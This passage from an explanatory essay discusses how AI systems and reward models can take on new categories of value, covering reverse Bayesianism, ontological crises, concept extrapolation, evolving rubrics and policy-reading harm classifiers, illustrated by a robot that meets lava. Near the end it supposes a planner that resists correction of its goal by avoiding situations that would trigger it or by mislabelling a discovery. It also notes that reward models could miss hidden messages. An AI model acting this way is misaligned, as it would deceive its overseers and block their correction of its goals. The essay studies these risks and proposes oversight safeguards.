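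*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) more broadly criticises reinforcement learning's usual formal models for assuming that the world in use matches the world in training. It adds that Bayesian methods need a defined set of hypotheses before they can calculate any uncertainty. The paper recommends learning from evolution, which maintains many different approaches at once and lets unexpected events eliminate the bad ones. This could make robots hardier, but survival is a poor test of a goal. Losses in a varied fleet would soon show that lava destroys robots, but not that Alice minds them crossing a neighbour's garden.

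### What happens to the old probabilities?

Ordinary Bayesian updating can rule out possibilities but can't add one, because a possibility with a probability of zero stays at zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding one. When a person becomes aware of a new consequence, the old possibilities all lose the same proportion of their probability, so their ratios stay fixed. If the new possibility gets probability $\delta$, each old probability $p$ becomes $(1 - \delta)p$.

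Suppose the robot assigns probability 2/3 to a patch being dirt and 1/3 to it being grass. Alice then tells it about lava, and it assigns lava probability 1/4. Dirt becomes $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$ and grass becomes $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$, so dirt is still twice as likely as grass. Softmax also preserves this ratio when a designer adds an output and leaves the other logits unchanged, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on their own logits.

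Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on a person's choices. One is that learning of a new consequence doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over the old consequences. The old utilities therefore carry over, and Alice's values for dirt, grass and target would stay the same after she learned of lava.

The theory doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where its starting probabilities come from either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that fewer probabilities have to be specified if the results of different actions are independent, because the probability of the newly discovered result under each action then determines all the rest. Results aren't always independent. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected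 sex are probably related, since both depend on how common the virus is.

### Objections to keeping the ratios fixed

Fixed ratios are doubtful when the new possibility resembles one old category more than another. Crusted lava looks like dirt and nothing like grass. If some of what the robot counted as dirt may really be lava, all of lava's probability should come from dirt:

| Possibility | Before | Lava takes from both | Lava takes only from dirt |
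|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Grass | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Lava | not considered | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A defender could say that the last column follows the rule too. If "dirt" meant "flat brown ground", the robot has split an old category in two, and flat brown ground is still twice as likely as grass. On this defence, the rule gives an answer only after somebody has decided what the old category meant. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Roussos would split the process into two stages, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to it, and argues that the first stage needs a theory before anyone can settle on a rule for the second.

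In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson ask whether the usual Bayesian caution about changing beliefs applies to new ideas. According to a Stockholm University abstract for a talk on their joint work, keeping probability ratios fixed is "not generally fitting", and they defend a more restricted principle.

Becoming aware of something can also be evidence. If the robot learns about lava because a surveyor found a volcano nearby, it should change its beliefs about what else grows there. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) deals with such cases by expanding the set of possibilities and updating on the evidence in the ordinary way. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory to allow discoveries that rule out something the person used to think possible. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who is slightly less than fully confident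 in their original probabilities may not appear to follow the rule, because a new idea can lead them to drop those probabilities altogether.

The experimental evidence is thin. Chakravarty and colleagues cite one experiment whose results fit the rule. They also cite a criticism that, for new consequences, the theory makes no definite predictions about choices among the actions actually available.

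The assumption that old values carry over seems at least as doubtful for goals. Alice penalised grass to protect her lawns, which was reasonable for the world she had in mind. After learning about lava, she might welcome a strip of grass between the path and the lava, and want the robot to use it.

Old training data need revision as well. Suppose raters have approved 10,000 videos of the robot, and in 2% of them it crosses lava that nobody recognised. Alice adds 50 new videos in which raters reject the robot for crossing lava. A reward model trained on all the videos would be trained on 200 lava crossings that raters approved and 50 that they rejected. Alice has to find and relabel the old ones, which she can do only if she kept the videos and not just a log that records the lava as "dirt".

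### When the old categories disappear

A more serious problem arises when a system replaces its whole model of the world and loses its old categories. Peter de Blanc described this in 2011 as an ontological crisis. An agent's utility function is defined over the states of one model, so when the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function is undefined for them. Alice's robot might replace its three labels with temperature, hardness and chemical composition, leaving no "dirt" category for the +0.1 to apply to.

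De Blanc explored matching the agent's old and new models by how they behave. The agent looks for a probabilistic mapping between new and old states under which both models predict similar changes. It then values each new state at the weighted average utility of the old states it maps to. If hot, crusted rock maps to dirt (utility 0.1) with weight 0.9 and to a target (utility 1) with weight 0.1, its value is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$.

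This gives the robot a usable goal, but each new state's value is an average of old values, so it must fall between −0.2 and +1. Lava still can't be rated worse than a lawn. Because the method only translates old values, it can't produce a new one for something the old model left out.

In his work on concept extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong instead studies how a person would want an idea to extend to new situations. In 2022 his company, Aligned AI, published a test called HappyFaces. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces carry the word "happy" and the others carry "sad", so a classifier could learn to use either the face or the word. In the unlabelled pictures, the face and the word can disagree, and the system has to discover both possible rules. This helps find a question to ask a person. But HappyFaces tests ambiguity between two rules that are visible in the data, one of which is intended,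 whereas lava requires a rule that neither the labels nor the old features suggest.

People may not have a ready answer when the system asks. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, a short post, objects to methods that assume a person already knows their true reward function. In its example, an AI asks someone what they want, hears "money", checks that they are sure, and then pursues money with disastrous results. The post suggests that people have only partial models of what they want, which work in ordinary situations, so the AI should ask about cases where things that usually go together do not, such as having plenty of money but being unable to buy anything. On this view, Alice may have no opinion about some kinds of ground until she is asked, and the wording of the question could affect what she decides.

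### Rubrics and harm policies that can change

Developers of language models already revise written goals, which are easier to extend than a list of classifier outputs. Some automate part of the work by having a language model write the criteria. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these qualities, and a reward model is trained on the pairs. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in its safety category rose by about 13%.

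However, the list doesn't grow during that training. Srivastava and colleagues also make the strong assumption that true quality depends only on the causal attributes, which the language model's list is meant to capture. They train the reward model to be insensitive to everything else by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. This discourages the reward model from preferring long answers, but two irrelevant answers would presumably be labeled a tie even if one contained a hidden message. If the language model fails to list a harm, training may teach the reward model to ignore it.

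Other methods add criteria during training. OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method from researchers at Scale AI, has a language model compare answers from the system in training with answers from a reference model and turn the differences into new criteria. The researchers reported improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The Allen Institute for AI trained DR Tulu, a research assistant it released in November 2025, with rubrics that change along with the model. Such methods can respond to tricks the model learns during training that a rubric written in advance might not cover.

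Harm classifiers can also work from a written policy that people revise. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a developer's policy each time they classify something. The developer can add a category of harm by editing the policy, without collecting examples and retraining. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. A longer policy may also lead to more errors, since Liao and colleagues found that judges missed more violations as the number of rules grew.

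A revisable policy makes a gap quicker to fix, but someone has to notice the gap first. If the policy doesn't cover a new kind of harm, a classifier that follows it faithfully will pass every example of that harm.

### Who approves a new category?

In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the person who corrects the robot also teaches it the new feature, and so approves it. When rubrics grow automatically, a language model may propose a criterion and apply it before anyone has read it. Companies decide for themselves what goes into documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. None of these arrangements guarantees a say for the people a new category affects, such as a neighbour whose garden the robot crosses.

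The system being graded can influence which criteria are added, even unintentionally. Comparing answers reveals only their differences, so if the model in training and the reference model make the same false claim, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against it. Training also penalises only the flaws that the rubric writer detects, so the flaws that remain will tend to be ones the rubric writer can't detect.

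A capable planner might also have a reason to keep its goal incomplete. Suppose Alice's robot labels lava as a target and earns +1 for each trip to it. The lava ruins the ground around it but doesn't damage the robot, which expects to make 100 more trips. If the robot helps Alice discover the lava, it could lose up to 100 points. Bobu and colleagues' robots don't plan around their own learning, but a system that did could avoid situations that prompt a correction to its goal, or suggest a harmless-sounding name for what it had found.

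Alice can reduce this risk by keeping the novelty detector and the raw logs out of the planner's control, and by having someone other than the robot propose the value. She could also let penalties for newly named ground apply at once, but require her approval before the robot can earn any reward there. If the robot wrongly avoids puddles in the meantime, it takes some unnecessary detours.
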